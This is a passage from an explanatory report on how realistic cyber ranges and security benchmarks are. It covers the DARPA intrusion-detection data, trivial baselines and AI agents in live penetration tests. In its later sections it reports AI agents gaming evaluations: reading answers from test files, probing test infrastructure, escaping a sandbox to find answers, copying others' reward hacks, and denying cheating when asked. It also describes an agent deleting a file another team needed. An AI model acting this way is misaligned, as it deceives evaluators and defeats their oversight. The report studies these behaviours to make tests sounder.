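On the simulated network, a detector could learn nearly all the harmless addresses, so an unfamiliar one was good evidence of an attack. The same rule would raise far too many false alarms at the university, where more than 13,000 new addresses appeared in the second half of the data. That is roughly 500 per recorded day, and DARPA's limit was 10 false alarms a day. More training could complete a long list of harmless addresses, but not one that keeps growing. A simulation could therefore have matched the university's total of 24,924 addresses and still have given detectors the same false advantage, if all of them had appeared on the first day.

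A large difference may also be harmless. The type-of-service header field had 4 values at Eyrie and 44 at the university, but it did not distinguish any attack in the test data. The time-to-live field did cause a problem, because several unrelated attacks carried values that never occurred in the training traffic. Mahoney and Chan confirmed the problem with a deliberately crude detector that examined one byte per packet.

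### More than one real network

Mahoney and Chan admitted that one server could not support general conclusions. A public web server attracts search engines and visitors from all over the world, and an air force base might attract fewer. Their recordings were also about three years newer than the DARPA data, came from behind a firewall, and included no sessions of telnet, an old remote-login program that Eyrie used. Mahoney and Chan found 33 suspicious web requests by hand, so the recordings were not free of attacks either. Differences in age and purpose could explain some of the gaps in the table, such as the number of browsers, but not why 12 million simulated packets included no damaged ones.

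*Benchmarking the Benchmark* (Layeghy, Gallagher and Portmann, 2021) compared a day of harmless traffic from each of two real networks, an Australian Internet provider's backbone and an engineering faculty at the University of Queensland, with the harmless traffic in three synthetic datasets published between 2015 and 2019. It compared nine features, including connection length, packet size and the number of sources contacting each destination. It measured the difference between distributions with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the least shifting needed to turn one distribution into the other.

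The two real networks resembled each other on most features, although they served quite different customers. The synthetic datasets also resembled one another, but differed clearly from the real traffic. This makes it less likely that Mahoney and Chan's result was a peculiarity of one server. However, Layeghy and colleagues searched the real traffic for anomalies and chose a day without any, which may have removed some of the crud. They also did not test whether detectors trained on the synthetic data would fail on the real networks.

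Including two or more real networks in the comparison also shows how much real networks differ from each other. A simulated network need not resemble them more closely than they resemble each other.

### Measuring a cyber range

The same method should work for cyber ranges, although none of these critics wrote about AI attackers. Builders would choose the properties that matter, measure them in the range and in several real networks, and publish the results. These properties would differ from the ones the critics measured, because an agent attacking "The Last Ones" gains nothing if incoming packets have 9 time-to-live values instead of 177. Background traffic matters mainly when defenders have to pick the attacker out of it or when it carries something worth stealing, such as a password.

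For an attacker, these properties are likely to matter more:

| Property | What to measure | Too easy if | Too hard if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosts | Number within reach of the foothold, and how many different configurations they have | There are few places to search | There are too few for accidental weaknesses to occur |
| Dead ends | Share of hosts and services that lead nowhere | Nearly every host is part of the route | Nearly everything is a decoy |
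| Patch levels | Age of missing security updates on each host | Old flaws are everywhere | Every host is fully up to date except at the planned weak points |
| Stored credentials | Passwords and keys that an intruder could find, and what they open | They lie in obvious places and open the next door | Only those on the planned route exist |
| User activity | Open sessions, logins crossing the network, files and messages left behind | Simulated users hand over secrets unusually often | There is nobody to deceive and nothing to intercept |
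| Network segments | Number of segments, and the connections that firewalls allow between them | Every host can reach every other | Firewalls block links that real companies leave open |

Suppose the share of hosts missing an important update varies from 5% to 30% across ten real companies. A cyber range where 20% of hosts lack one would be unremarkable, but one where 80% do would resemble hardly any real company. With data from only one company, it would be impossible to tell whether either cyber range was unusual.

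Host counts can mislead in the same way as Mahoney and Chan's address counts. Twenty copies of one server give an attacker hardly more to work out than one does. Builders could therefore plot the number of different configurations against the number of hosts examined. The curve for a cloned range will flatten almost at once, but the curve for a real network is unlikely to flatten so soon because its machines vary in age and owner.

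*AgentCyberRange* already publishes the figures needed for the simulated side of the comparison. Its eight company-like ranges contain 156 hosts on 39 networks, of which 43 hosts belong to an attack route and 113 are decoys. It also lists the techniques each range requires, such as reusing a stolen password. It gives no matching figures for real companies, which are much harder to get because companies don't like to disclose their unpatched machines and forgotten passwords. Firms that test the security of many clients could perhaps publish totals without naming anyone.

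### Differences that help and hinder the attacker

AISI says its ranges are easier targets than real environments, chiefly because they lack active defenders and defensive tools. Their small size probably makes them easier too. On *AgentCyberRange*, agents wasted many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness. GPT-5.5 solved 31.7% of the internal network tasks when given only the address of its entry point, and 46.3% when given more concrete hints. In a separate set of web application tasks, it found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the start page, but only 11% of those six interactions away. Searching is evidently a large part of the work, and a range with few dead ends requires much less of it.

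Other differences make a range harder than a real network. Its designers may have planned only one route to the goal, whereas an attacker on a real network can use any weakness that has built up over the years. Real employees reuse passwords, leave sessions open and reply to fraudulent emails, but a range includes none of this unless someone builds it. An agent could therefore fail on a range and still break into an ordinary company, so evaluators should not treat a range score as an upper limit on what a model can do, even when the range has no defenders.

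### AI agents and professionals on a live network

The most direct check is to run agents on a real network, with its owner's permission. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*. A penetration test is an authorised attack meant to find weaknesses before criminals do. The target was the computer science department's network at a large research university, with about 8,000 hosts on 12 subnets.

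Ten professionals took part for a flat fee of $2,000 each, with four days of access and up to ten hours of active work. The professionals and the AI agents all started with a student's account and the same kind of virtual machine. The researchers tested six existing agents and one of their own, called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model sends out sub-agents and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submission. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

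Each valid finding earned points for severity and for technical difficulty. This selection shows the agents that found anything, with the highest- and lowest-scoring professionals for comparison:

| Participant | Findings submitted | Valid | Total score | Cybench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | – |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 | – |
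| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 | 48.6% |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 | – |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | – |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 | 35% |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 | 45.9% |

The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Of the other agents, two refused the task and one got stuck in early reconnaissance, so all three found nothing. These were 2025 models, and the best models of late 2026 are far stronger, so the scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can do but still useful for comparing tests.

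The last column gives results on Cybench, the set of capture-the-flag tasks. With GPT-5 as the model, ARTEMIS and CyAgent scored almost the same on Cybench, but ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much on the live network. The two CyAgent versions also ranked in the opposite order on the live network, though this may be chance, since each ran only once. The large gap between ARTEMIS and CyAgent fits the researchers' explanation that ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep going on a big network without adding to its knowledge of hacking. A single-server puzzle gives little scope for such help. Lin and colleagues did not run the agents on a cyber range, so whether a range would have predicted the live results better is unknown.

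The researchers also rejected about a third of the agents' submissions (14 of 41) as false or duplicate, but only 2 of the professionals' 71. In one case, ARTEMIS reported logging in with a default password because the server had returned "200 OK", but the server had sent it back to the login page. A person looking at the screen would have seen this immediately. On a live network, somebody has to investigate every such report.

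To find out why ARTEMIS had missed some of the professionals' findings, the researchers gave it hints about four of them. It then found each at least once, which suggests that it could exploit the weaknesses but had trouble noticing them. This agrees with the effect of hints on *AgentCyberRange* and is a good reason to prioritize dead ends among the properties to measure.

### Figures from the university network

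The study also gives a few figures for a real network that can be compared with those for the ranges. The university had about 670 hosts per subnet, while *AgentCyberRange* has four per network and "The Last Ones" about five. The professionals found 49 different vulnerabilities, about one for every 160 hosts. On *AgentCyberRange*, more than one host in four is on an attack route. The comparison is rough, because one vulnerability can affect several machines and ten people will not have found them all. But the difference is large enough that an agent on the university network clearly had far more to search.

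On the other hand, the university's network offered far more ways to succeed than a range with one planned route. The university scanned for known flaws every month and enforced strict patching, yet every professional found at least one critical vulnerability that gave system or administrator access. Two of the vulnerabilities were found by most of the professionals, but most of the others were found by only one or two people. More testers would probably have found more, much as longer recordings at Mahoney and Chan's server kept turning up new addresses.

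Real networks also have crud. One old management server used encryption so outdated that modern browsers would not open its page, and the professionals gave up on it. ARTEMIS, which worked from the command line, set its download tool to ignore the problem and got in. Eighty percent of the professionals took over another product through its graphical interface, but ARTEMIS did not manage this without hints. A range builder would remove the opportunity on the old server by installing only tidy, current machines, and would remove the graphical obstacle by making everything accessible from the command line.

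### The price of realism

Testing on a live network can slow or stop its services, and a careless exploit may change or expose data. Lin and colleagues had one person watching each agent, able to stop it at any time, while the university's IT staff monitored the network. The researchers saw no agent leave the permitted area. But the test was less realistic because the IT staff knew about it and let through suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. An artificial target still leaves some danger if agents can reach the Internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

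Repeating a live test is harder still. The university had to fix the reported vulnerabilities before Lin and colleagues published, so nobody can now run a newer model against the same network. The study also had too few participants for meaningful statistical tests. The researchers plan to build replicas of real environments that others can rerun.

Comparing a replica with its original also requires a score that works on both. The step count from "The Last Ones" would not work on a live network, because nobody has divided one into 32 steps. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde and Mendes, 2026) proposes scoring agents by the vulnerabilities they find and can support with evidence, using an expert list that grows as agents discover real flaws missing from it. If several agents ranked in much the same order on the replica and the live network, evaluators would have some reason to trust the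 replica for testing later models.

Some tests on real systems carry less risk. The UK Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* starts from the concern that synthetic tests give only a limited understanding of real-world use. The teams it describes had models scan the government's public source code. The scans produced 407 findings in a month for £13,000 in tokens, without attacking any running service, but they provide little evidence of whether a model could move through a network.

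AISI's two-week search for configuration errors came closer, because it used a staging copy, where an organisation tests changes before they go live. According to AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the agents started with an ordinary researcher's access. The copy had the same defences as the original but no real data, and it was separate from the system staff used. One model found a five-step chain that led to other users' data, for less than £150 in tokens. AISI had created the weaknesses by accident, whereas a range designer has to plant them deliberately. But a staging copy has no ordinary users either, so an agent that relied on intercepting their logins or deceiving them would still look weaker than it is.

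## Looking for ways to pass without the skill

A simulated network can match real ones on every property its builders measured and still contain a cue they overlooked. One way to find such cues is to build a solver that lacks the skill and see how well it scores. Mahoney and Chan built a detector that, in their words, "could not possibly work" and tested it on the 1999 DARPA data.

### A detector that reads one byte

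The detector contained no information about attacks. It examined only the packets that outside machines sent to open connections to machines on the base, and it read one byte from each, always at the same position. During training, it recorded which of the byte's 256 possible values occurred. During the test, it raised an alarm for any value it had not recorded, unless another such value had appeared in the previous minute.

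Mahoney and Chan chose which byte the detector would read without using the test data. They trained it on the first week of traffic, tried different byte positions on the 43 labelled attacks of the second week, and kept the positions that detected at least one attack for every ten false alarms. They then retrained the detector with each of these positions on the third week and ran it on the two test weeks. The traffic they used contained traces of 177 of the 201 attacks in those test weeks.

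The best version read the third byte of the source address, which is the 2 in an address such as 192.0.2.1. It caught 79 of the 177 attacks, or 45%, with 43 false alarms, fewer than the 100 the rules allowed over the ten test days. The top four systems in 1999 caught between 40% and 55%. The comparison is rough, because the laboratory scored each system only on the attacks it was designed to detect, but a detector that reads one byte should not have scored close to them.

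They then added real traffic from their university server to both the training and the test recordings. Some of the results were:

| Byte examined | Attacks caught, simulated traffic | False alarms | Attacks caught, real traffic added | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source address, third byte | 79 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Source address, first byte | 64 | 41 | 4 | 0 |
| Time-to-live | 24 | 4 | 5 | 43 |
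| TCP window size, high byte | 15 | 2 | 7 | 112 |
| Destination port, high byte | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1,664 |

With real traffic added, the best version raised no alarms, true or false, presumably because real visitors had already supplied every value of that byte during training. The earlier score had depended on the simulated base having few harmless unfamiliar visitors. Many of the attacks it caught were on public web, mail and file servers, where such visitors should be normal. Checking the first byte of the address still caught one kind of attack, a flood that forges its source addresses from an unassigned range, which is a sensible reason for an alarm.

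The experiment shows that a score of 45% on this traffic is no evidence of skill in an anomaly detector. It does not show that the 1999 entrants relied on the same cue. The best of them generally combined anomaly detection with signatures of known attacks, and Mahoney and Chan thought the artefacts might matter little to signature detectors. Those entrants also used the victims' own logs, which came from real machines. Mahoney and Chan had a personal reason to investigate, since many of the detections made by four detectors they had built turned out to depend on such cues.

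### Where the time-to-live cue came from

One of those four, called PHAD, caught many attacks because the time-to-live value of hostile packets was one lower than that of background traffic. An operating system gives this counter a standard starting value, often 255 or 128, and each router the packet crosses subtracts one. Seven unrelated attacks, including a flood, a probe and a remote-control program, arrived with the unfamiliar values 253 or 126. The hostile packets had apparently crossed one more router than the harmless ones.

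Mahoney and Chan attributed this to the layout of the test bed. The laboratory had generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, even where both used the same network address. The address in a packet was therefore simulated, but the counter reflected how the machines were actually connected.

The separation was probably deliberate. Launching most attacks from a dedicated machine made the 1999 attacks easy to label, but it also seems to have let any detector that read the counter identify them. Any difference in how a builder generates attacks and harmless activity can become a cue of this kind.

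Another artefact came from simulating an attack instead of running it. Most of the attacks used published attack code, but the laboratory simulated smurf, a flooding attack that could not run directly on its flat network. The simulated packets contained checksum errors, which made them identifiable because the rest of the traffic had none. In a real smurf attack, the packets come from uninvolved machines, which would not be expected to produce such errors.

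### Mixing in real traffic

Mahoney and Chan did not want to discard data that was so expensive to make. They considered Internet traffic too complex to synthesise accurately, but thought the laboratory had simulated most of the attacks correctly. They therefore kept the labelled attacks and added one hour of real background traffic to each hour of simulated traffic, changing the real traffic's timestamps so that it appeared to arrive during the simulation.

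They left the simulated background in place, because it hardly matters once the real traffic is there. Suppose a property takes *r*<sub>S</sub> different values in the simulated traffic and *r*<sub>R</sub> in the real traffic. The number in the mixture, *r*<sub>M</sub>, must then satisfy

max(*r*<sub>S</sub>, *r*<sub>R</sub>) ≤ *r*<sub>M</sub> ≤ *r*<sub>S</sub> + *r*<sub>R</sub>.

The simulated traffic has 29 client addresses and the real traffic has 24,924, so the mixture has between 24,924 and 24,953, depending on how many addresses appear in both. At every moment of the recording, the number of addresses seen so far in the mixture is at least the number in the real traffic and at most the sum of the two, so new addresses keep appearing about as fast as they do in real traffic.

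SPADE, a detector written by someone else, scores connections by how rare their combination of addresses and ports is. In a mode that included the source address, it caught six attacks on the simulated traffic and only one or two on the mixed traffic. In its default mode, which ignores the source address, it caught eight on the simulated traffic and between seven and nine on the mixed traffic. The numbers are small, but the test suggests that adding traffic hurt detection that used the source address, the suspected cue, rather than making every detector worse.

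Mahoney and Chan's most detailed results are for LERAD, another of their detectors, which learns rules from harmless traffic, such as which words normally open a request to a mail server. They went through its detections and judged whether the feature behind each one could plausibly reveal that attack, using criteria they admitted were somewhat subjective. An unfamiliar source address was a good reason to suspect someone of guessing the password to a private account, but not to suspect a visitor to a public website. At 100 false alarms, 49 of LERAD's 87 detections on the simulated traffic were plausible (56%), against 25 of 30 on the mixed traffic (83%). Source addresses accounted for 26 of the detections on the simulated traffic and none on the mixed traffic.

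Mixing in real traffic removed 33 of the 38 implausible detections, but it also removed 24 of the 49 plausible ones. Real traffic contains so many harmless oddities that some reasonable rules raise too many false alarms. LERAD discards any rule that raises an alarm in the last tenth of its training data, and it discarded half of its rules with real traffic, compared with 10% to 20% without it. Scores on mixed data are therefore lower partly because an artefact is gone and partly because detecting attacks in real traffic is hard.

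The method works only where there is enough real traffic of the right kind. The university recordings contained no telnet and very little file transfer, so the researchers could not test cues in those sessions. The recordings also had only one destination, the server itself, compared with 16 in the simulation, and all five of LERAD's remaining implausible detections depended on destination addresses. A detector might also have learned to tell real traffic from simulated traffic, so for SPADE the researchers spread the real traffic at random over the addresses of the four victim machines. They could not rule out that unlabelled attacks in the real traffic had hidden some of the simulated ones. Privacy concerns usually prevent the release of real traffic, so others can only partly repeat such an experiment.

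McHugh had pointed out that a participant could take a shortcut by watching only the few machines that attackers regularly targeted. Adding traffic to a single server would not reveal this shortcut, but evaluators could test for it by running the same detector twice, once on all the traffic and once on only the traffic to those machines. The fall in false alarms would measure how much a participant could gain just from knowing where to look.

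### Trivial baselines for AI agents

A similar check for AI agents is to run solvers that ought to fail. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The right response leaves the airline's records unchanged, so an agent that returns nothing passes all of these tasks. That agent scored 38%, while one based on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, scored 35%.

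Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks against two conditions. An agent should be able to solve a task only if it has the skill being tested, and the scoring should record a success only if the agent solved the task. Seven benchmarks violated the first condition and seven violated the second. Some faults lowered scores instead of raising them. In one benchmark, changes to outside websites had broken 13 of 46 browser tasks.

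For a cyber range, a set of trivial baselines might look like this:

| Baseline | Expected result | What a better result would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An agent that does nothing | No steps completed | The range counts something as done before the run begins |
| A program that submits likely answers without looking at the network | No correct answers | The answers are too easy to guess |
| A capable model with no connection to the range | No steps completed | The instructions give answers away, or the model has seen published solutions |
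| A standard scanning script with no model behind it | A few early steps at most | The route requires little judgement |
| A program that picks hosts by one superficial property | No better than picking at random | The builders made the vulnerable hosts differently from the rest |

The last row most resembles the one-byte detector. Suppose the builders of a range set up five vulnerable hosts by hand and copy fifteen decoys from a template. The five might differ from the decoys in their names or file dates, and an agent could find them without examining the software. On *AgentCyberRange*, where 43 of 156 hosts lie on an attack route, picking hosts at random would be right 28% of the time. If picking them by name were right 90% of the time, the names would be revealing the route. Some cues would also help an attacker on a real network. Old software, for example, tends to have more holes. Evaluators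 would therefore have to decide which cues are realistic and which are artefacts of the range, much as Mahoney and Chan did for source addresses.

A trivial baseline is unlikely to finish "The Last Ones", but it might complete some of the steps and so score above zero on the published average. Evaluators should record which steps each baseline completes and publish the best baseline score alongside the models' scores. Readers could then judge a model by how far it outscores an agent with no skill.

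If every baseline scored zero, that would be reassuring but not conclusive, because each baseline can find only the kind of shortcut it was built for. Odd patterns in trial runs may reveal others. Zhu and colleagues advise looking for agents that fail easy tasks, which suggests the tasks may be impossible, or that solve only hard ones, which suggests those tasks may contain a shortcut. They applied this to CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, after noticing that agents always seemed to succeed at one type of attack. The agents could directly reach a server that was meant to be reachable only through the application, and closing that path lowered their success rate by 10%. A separate fault in the marking had inflated scores by 32.5%.

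*Automating ML for Science* (2026), a similar example from outside security, tests whether agents can improve machine-learning methods for scientific problems. Pilot runs on the original code exposed shortcuts, so the final version keeps the test data away from the agent and has a separate agent calculate the score.

Once evaluators suspect a cue, they can change it and test again. On a range, they might rename the hosts, assign new addresses and reset the file dates while leaving every vulnerability in place. An agent that relies on skill should do about as well as before. If an agent's score falls, the change may have removed a shortcut, or it may have made the work harder for some other reason, as adding real traffic did for LERAD. A third version of the range, with an equally large change to something irrelevant, would help distinguish these explanations, as SPADE's default mode did.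 But ten runs per version are too few to detect a modest difference, so evaluators would also need to check the logs to see whether the agent used the cue.

### Agents that look for shortcuts themselves

The DARPA artefacts affected detectors that only read the data evaluators gave them. An AI agent can search for shortcuts and may find some that nobody suspected. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) discusses the 2026 Berkeley audit *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, in which agents exploited weaknesses in the tests themselves, with a 100% exploitation rate on several benchmarks, including SWE-bench (software repairs) and Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks). The audit encouraged its agents to cheat, so the result measures how weak the benchmarks were, not how often an ordinary agent would exploit them.

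The best evidence on ordinary agents in hacking tests comes from *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study by the security company Dreadnode. It gave 22 models 23 offensive cyber tasks under three sets of instructions, audited all 1,518 transcripts, and found that all but one of the models cheated. Under the basic instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. Without those passes, the average was 26.1%, and some models' scores had been up to five times too high.

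Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. Under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure, the measured tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than without one. The models also searched the web less and probed the test's infrastructure more, so a warning may shift cheating into forms that are harder to spot.

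Earlier audits had found much less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by the US standards agency NIST, which found cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs, and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The 0.3% is lower partly because it counts all logs, including failed runs, which usually contain no successful cheat. Differences in models, tasks or Internet access may explain the gap between 3.4% and 37.1%, since both are percentages of successful runs.

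AISI counted attempts to cheat, whether or not they worked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. Some attempts were guessed answers, which a trivial baseline would also submit. In one case, a configuration error had made a task impossible, and the model kept looking for a way to finish until it set off a security alarm. Impossible tasks can evidently encourage cheating, which is one more reason to find them in trial runs.

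The lowest recent rates come from the security company Gray Swan, whose *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In the December 2026 results, the share was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds figures of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

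Models differ a great deal, but the 0.8% does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat in one run out of 125 on a cyber range. Gray Swan uses ordinary tasks and a broad definition of cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team still needed. This is bad behaviour, but it differs from stealing the answers to a test. An agent on a range is also meant to break into things, and has the tools and perhaps 100 million tokens to do so. Evaluators therefore need to measure the rate on their own range.

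### When cheating takes skill

Abdelnabi and colleagues raise a difficulty peculiar to security tests, where they argue that cheating and competence come from the same underlying capability. In most fields, cheating lets a test-taker avoid using the skill that the test measures. But an agent that breaks into the marking system of a hacking test has found and exploited a weakness in a computer system, which is the ability the evaluators wanted to measure.

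This is true of only some shortcuts. Copying an answer from a web page or an unprotected file takes almost no hacking ability, but escaping from a well-built sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain the agent, may take more than the task itself. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment to look for the answers to a cyber evaluation, and few people took this as proof that the agents lacked hacking skill. Even so, an escape shows that the agent can defeat that sandbox, not that it can take over a company's network, which is what the test was meant to measure. Evaluators should report the escape separately, and a government might well find it more worrying than a success on the range.

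Counting cheats as failures can also be misleading. A model that finds the answer online has no reason to keep working, even if it could have solved the task honestly. The 26.1% in Dreadnode's study is therefore more like a lower limit on what the models could do without cheating. METR's two estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed so widely because of how cheats were counted, and neither may be accurate. It is better to close the shortcut and run the task again.

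It can also be hard to tell a shortcut from a clever attack. On "Zero Energy", every successful route was one that AISI had not deliberately planted. A workable rule would be to count a success if the agent exploited part of the fictional company, such as a badly configured server, but not if it exploited the machinery that runs or marks the test. A password that the range's builders forgot to delete from a company server would still be hard to classify, because it is an accident of the test but real administrators forget passwords too. Evaluators should write down how they will treat such cases before they know which models benefit.

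Abdelnabi and colleagues conclude that the test environment has to be more secure than the target inside it, because otherwise the agent may find it easier to attack the test than to do the task. They distinguish inner protections, which rely on the agent's willingness to follow the rules, from outer ones, such as strong isolation and keeping the answers on a separate system. Most benchmarks rely almost entirely on inner protections. They also suggest telling an agent to cheat and giving it a fixed budget, such as $10,000. If the agent fails, and the real tasks cost less than that to solve, cheating is probably not the easier way to a high score.

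An agent that looks for ways to pass without the skill is a more demanding baseline than an agent that does nothing, and it would suit AI ranges well. But its result soon goes out of date, because a range that resisted GPT-5.6 Sol might not resist GPT-6.2 Astra. The agent should therefore be at least as capable as the models that will take the test, and it should not refuse requests to attack the test.

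### Hidden markers and transcript review

No environment is perfectly secure, so evaluators also need ways to detect cheating that succeeds. Abdelnabi and colleagues recommend canaries, which are random values hidden where an honest solver has no reason to look. If an agent repeats one, it has looked where it should not have, and its score is invalid. Researchers already put such values into benchmark data to find out later whether a model has trained on it.

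On a cyber range, canaries belong in the infrastructure around the simulated company rather than in the company itself, because searching through other people's files is a large part of an intruder's job. Canaries don't detect an agent that reads the forbidden file but has no reason to repeat the value, so it would help to log every access to the places where the canaries are hidden.

Reading the transcripts can catch cheating that canaries miss. AISI has people check the runs behind its published results for cheating, and since October it has monitored its evaluations as they run, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Reviewers cannot rely on asking the model instead, because most of the models AISI examined would not admit to cheating, as Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026).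 茄子 adds that the models' written reasoning did not reveal every case. Reviewers therefore need a record of the commands and connections, and Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest collecting it outside the agent's environment, where the agent should not be able to alter it.

The transcript of a run with a 100-million-token budget can be far too long for anyone to read closely. *Automating ML for Science* compares an auditing agent's judgements with people's, then uses the agent to inspect every run. Evaluators who do the same should publish how often the agent and the human reviewers disagreed. They could also have people focus on the successful runs. Undetected cheating in one of the three completed runs could overturn the finding that a model can take over the network, whereas cheating in one of the seven failed runs would change much less.

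### Leftovers between runs

An agent can also benefit from another agent's work without either of them cheating. The research organisation RAND gave Claude models a set of capture-the-flag tasks that people had struggled with in an earlier study, even with help from chatbots. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that one model used progress that a different model had already made, which saved time and money. Its result was therefore partly the other model's work.

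Access left over from earlier runs can greatly inflate a success rate. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of completing a range from a clean start, but always succeeds once an earlier success has left a way in. Run *k* then succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9<sup>*k*</sup>. The expected number of successes over ten runs is about 4.1, compared with one if every run started clean. The usual confidence interval would not reveal the error, because it assumes that the runs are independent.

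Rebuilding the simulated company's machines between runs doesn't remove leftovers stored elsewhere. In one benchmark that Zhu and colleagues describe, correct answers remained in the memory of a graphics processor, where the next program could read them. On a range, evaluators would also have to reset the agent's own machine and the program that records completed steps, and delete any notes the agent kept. Two of the checks described above can test whether the reset worked. If evaluators run an agent that does nothing straight after a successful attack, the range should record no completed steps. And if the range creates new random flags for every run, an agent that submits an old one must have found something left over.

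Notes need particular care because they can pass on cheats as well as progress. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, although agents working alone rarely did. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record marked it as rejected. When given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. These agents worked in teams rather than taking a test one after another, but the results suggest that a reset should also remove failed attempts and that an agent's memory should not carry over between runs.

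Real intruders do sometimes find systems that someone else has already broken into. Sperisen and colleagues warn that agents may exploit systems whose owners have only partly cleaned up after an earlier attack, faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest. A range could test this by planting the same traces of an old break-in before every run. The evaluators would then know what help each agent had received and could compare its results with those from a clean network.

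## Checking tasks, success records and permitted scope

Even a test without shortcuts or leftovers gives wrong scores if its record of what happened is wrong. In the DARPA evaluations, that record was the labels, and on a cyber range it is the log of completed steps and captured flags. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as an attack, a step or a success, and a bad decision is hard to spot from the final scores.

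### Attacks that only the attacker could recognise

Lincoln Laboratory counted an event as an attack because its own staff had launched it as one. Brugger (2007), in *KDD Cup '99 dataset (Network Intrusion) considered harmful*, explained why this required an artificial network. Nobody can know the intention behind every connection on a real network, and if anyone could, research on intrusion detection would be unnecessary.

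A detector has only packets and logs to work from. In McHugh's example, a machine may legitimately check whether another offers a service before trying to use it, and an attacker looking for a way in may send the same packets. An observer might become suspicious if the other machine answers and the sender does nothing with the answer, but McHugh thought an observer could infer nothing if no answer comes. The label "probe" could therefore depend on the sender's intent, which was not in the data.

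Stealthy attacks make this worse, because a scan that waits a minute between packets can look like a series of unrelated enquiries. McHugh warned that evaluators could insert patterns that also occur naturally in background traffic and label them as attacks. A detector that ignored such a pattern would be scored as missing an attack, while one that flagged it would also flag harmless traffic with the same pattern.

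One solution McHugh considered is a threshold that both the evaluators and the participants know. Suppose the evaluators define a probe as contact with more than 20 ports on one machine within an hour. A scan of one port a minute is then an attack, but a scan of one port every five minutes is not, whatever the sender intended, and a detector is correct not to report it. The number 20 is arbitrary, but it gives everyone the same task. McHugh found no sign that the laboratory and the participants had agreed on any such definition. Tavallaee and colleagues made the same criticism nine years later.

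Real organisations can settle these questions with a security policy that states what users and outsiders may do. The laboratory stated no policy for the 1998 test, and its policy for 1999 was loose. A clear policy makes it possible to judge conduct without judging motives. If certain files must stay on the base, copying them elsewhere is a violation even if the person copying them meant well. The 1999 class of file thefts was defined this way, but a port scan does not violate a policy that does not mention scanning.

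McHugh's other example was a message too long for the program receiving it. If the message contains machine code written for the victim's computer, somebody almost certainly meant to take over the computer. But an attacker who only wants to crash the program can fill the message with anything, and it may then look just like a message that a faulty program sent by accident.

The problem affected some labels more than others. Overflowing a buffer in a system program to gain administrator rights from an ordinary account is an attack by any sensible definition. Probes are the most doubtful class, and by McHugh's figures they made up 64 of the 311 attacks in the 1998 data, about a fifth.

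### Labels that did not fit the data

A label can correctly name the intended attack even when the recorded traffic doesn't match it. Checksum errors in the simulated smurf packets made the attack easy to identify, but they could also cause a good detector to fail. A detector that discarded damaged packets before analysing the rest might miss the simulated flood but catch a real one.

An attack may also leave no trace in the data a detector receives, which makes it impossible to detect. Mahoney and Chan's version of the 1999 traffic had 24 such attacks. McHugh pointed out that the program recording the traffic can lose packets when overloaded. He thought this unlikely at Eyrie's low data rates, but he found no sign that anyone had checked. The laboratory's staff verified the attacks by hand, with great effort, but McHugh could not find out what this involved, so outsiders could not judge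 which errors it would have caught.

The conversion to KDD Cup 99 added errors. After the test table had been in use for a decade, Tavallaee and colleagues found two invalid rows in it, numbers 136,489 and 136,497. Both list the service as "ICMP", which is a protocol for control messages between machines. Two rows out of 311,027 make no difference to a score, but a program that compared each column with a list of permitted values would have found them in seconds.

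Identical rows with different labels would be more serious. The table reduces each connection to 41 features, so an attack and a harmless connection may have identical rows. If 60 of 100 identical rows are labelled normal and 40 attack, the best possible classifier will get 40 wrong.

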